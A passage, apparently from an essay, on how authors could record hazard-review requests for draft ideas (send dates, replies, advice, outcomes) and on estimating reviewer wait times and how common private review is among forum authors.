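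A lack of reply is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be busy, unimpressed, or too alarmed to put anything in writing, or may never have received the message. One LessWrong user requested feedback on a draft and checked for a reply for several days before deciding that the request probably hadn't gone through. They later learned that the feedback service depended on a chat tool they had switched off. It is therefore worth sending one reminder before assuming a reviewer is unavailable.

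### Records that would allow an estimate

Authors could collect most of the missing data without revealing any ideas. For each request, they would need to write down:

- the date they sent it
- the date of the answer, or that none came
- the advice: post, post with cuts, share privately, wait or drop
- what they did in the end

Leaving unanswered requests out of the records makes the waits look much too short. Suppose an author sends ten requests and gets answers to six of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 days, while the other four people still haven't replied after two months. The average wait for the answered requests is under seven days, but the median for all ten is 14.5 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers.

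Someone trusted, perhaps a funder or the LessWrong team, could combine many authors' records and publish yearly totals. To learn how common private review is, they would also have to survey authors who never requested a review. A random sample of 200 forum authors would give a rough answer. If 5% of them had asked for a hazard review in the past year, the true share among all forum authors would probably be between 2% and 8%.

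The last item on the list would need an update if someone else later published an idea that an author had withheld. A post would have made the idea public earlier, by roughly the time between the author's decision to withhold it and that publication.
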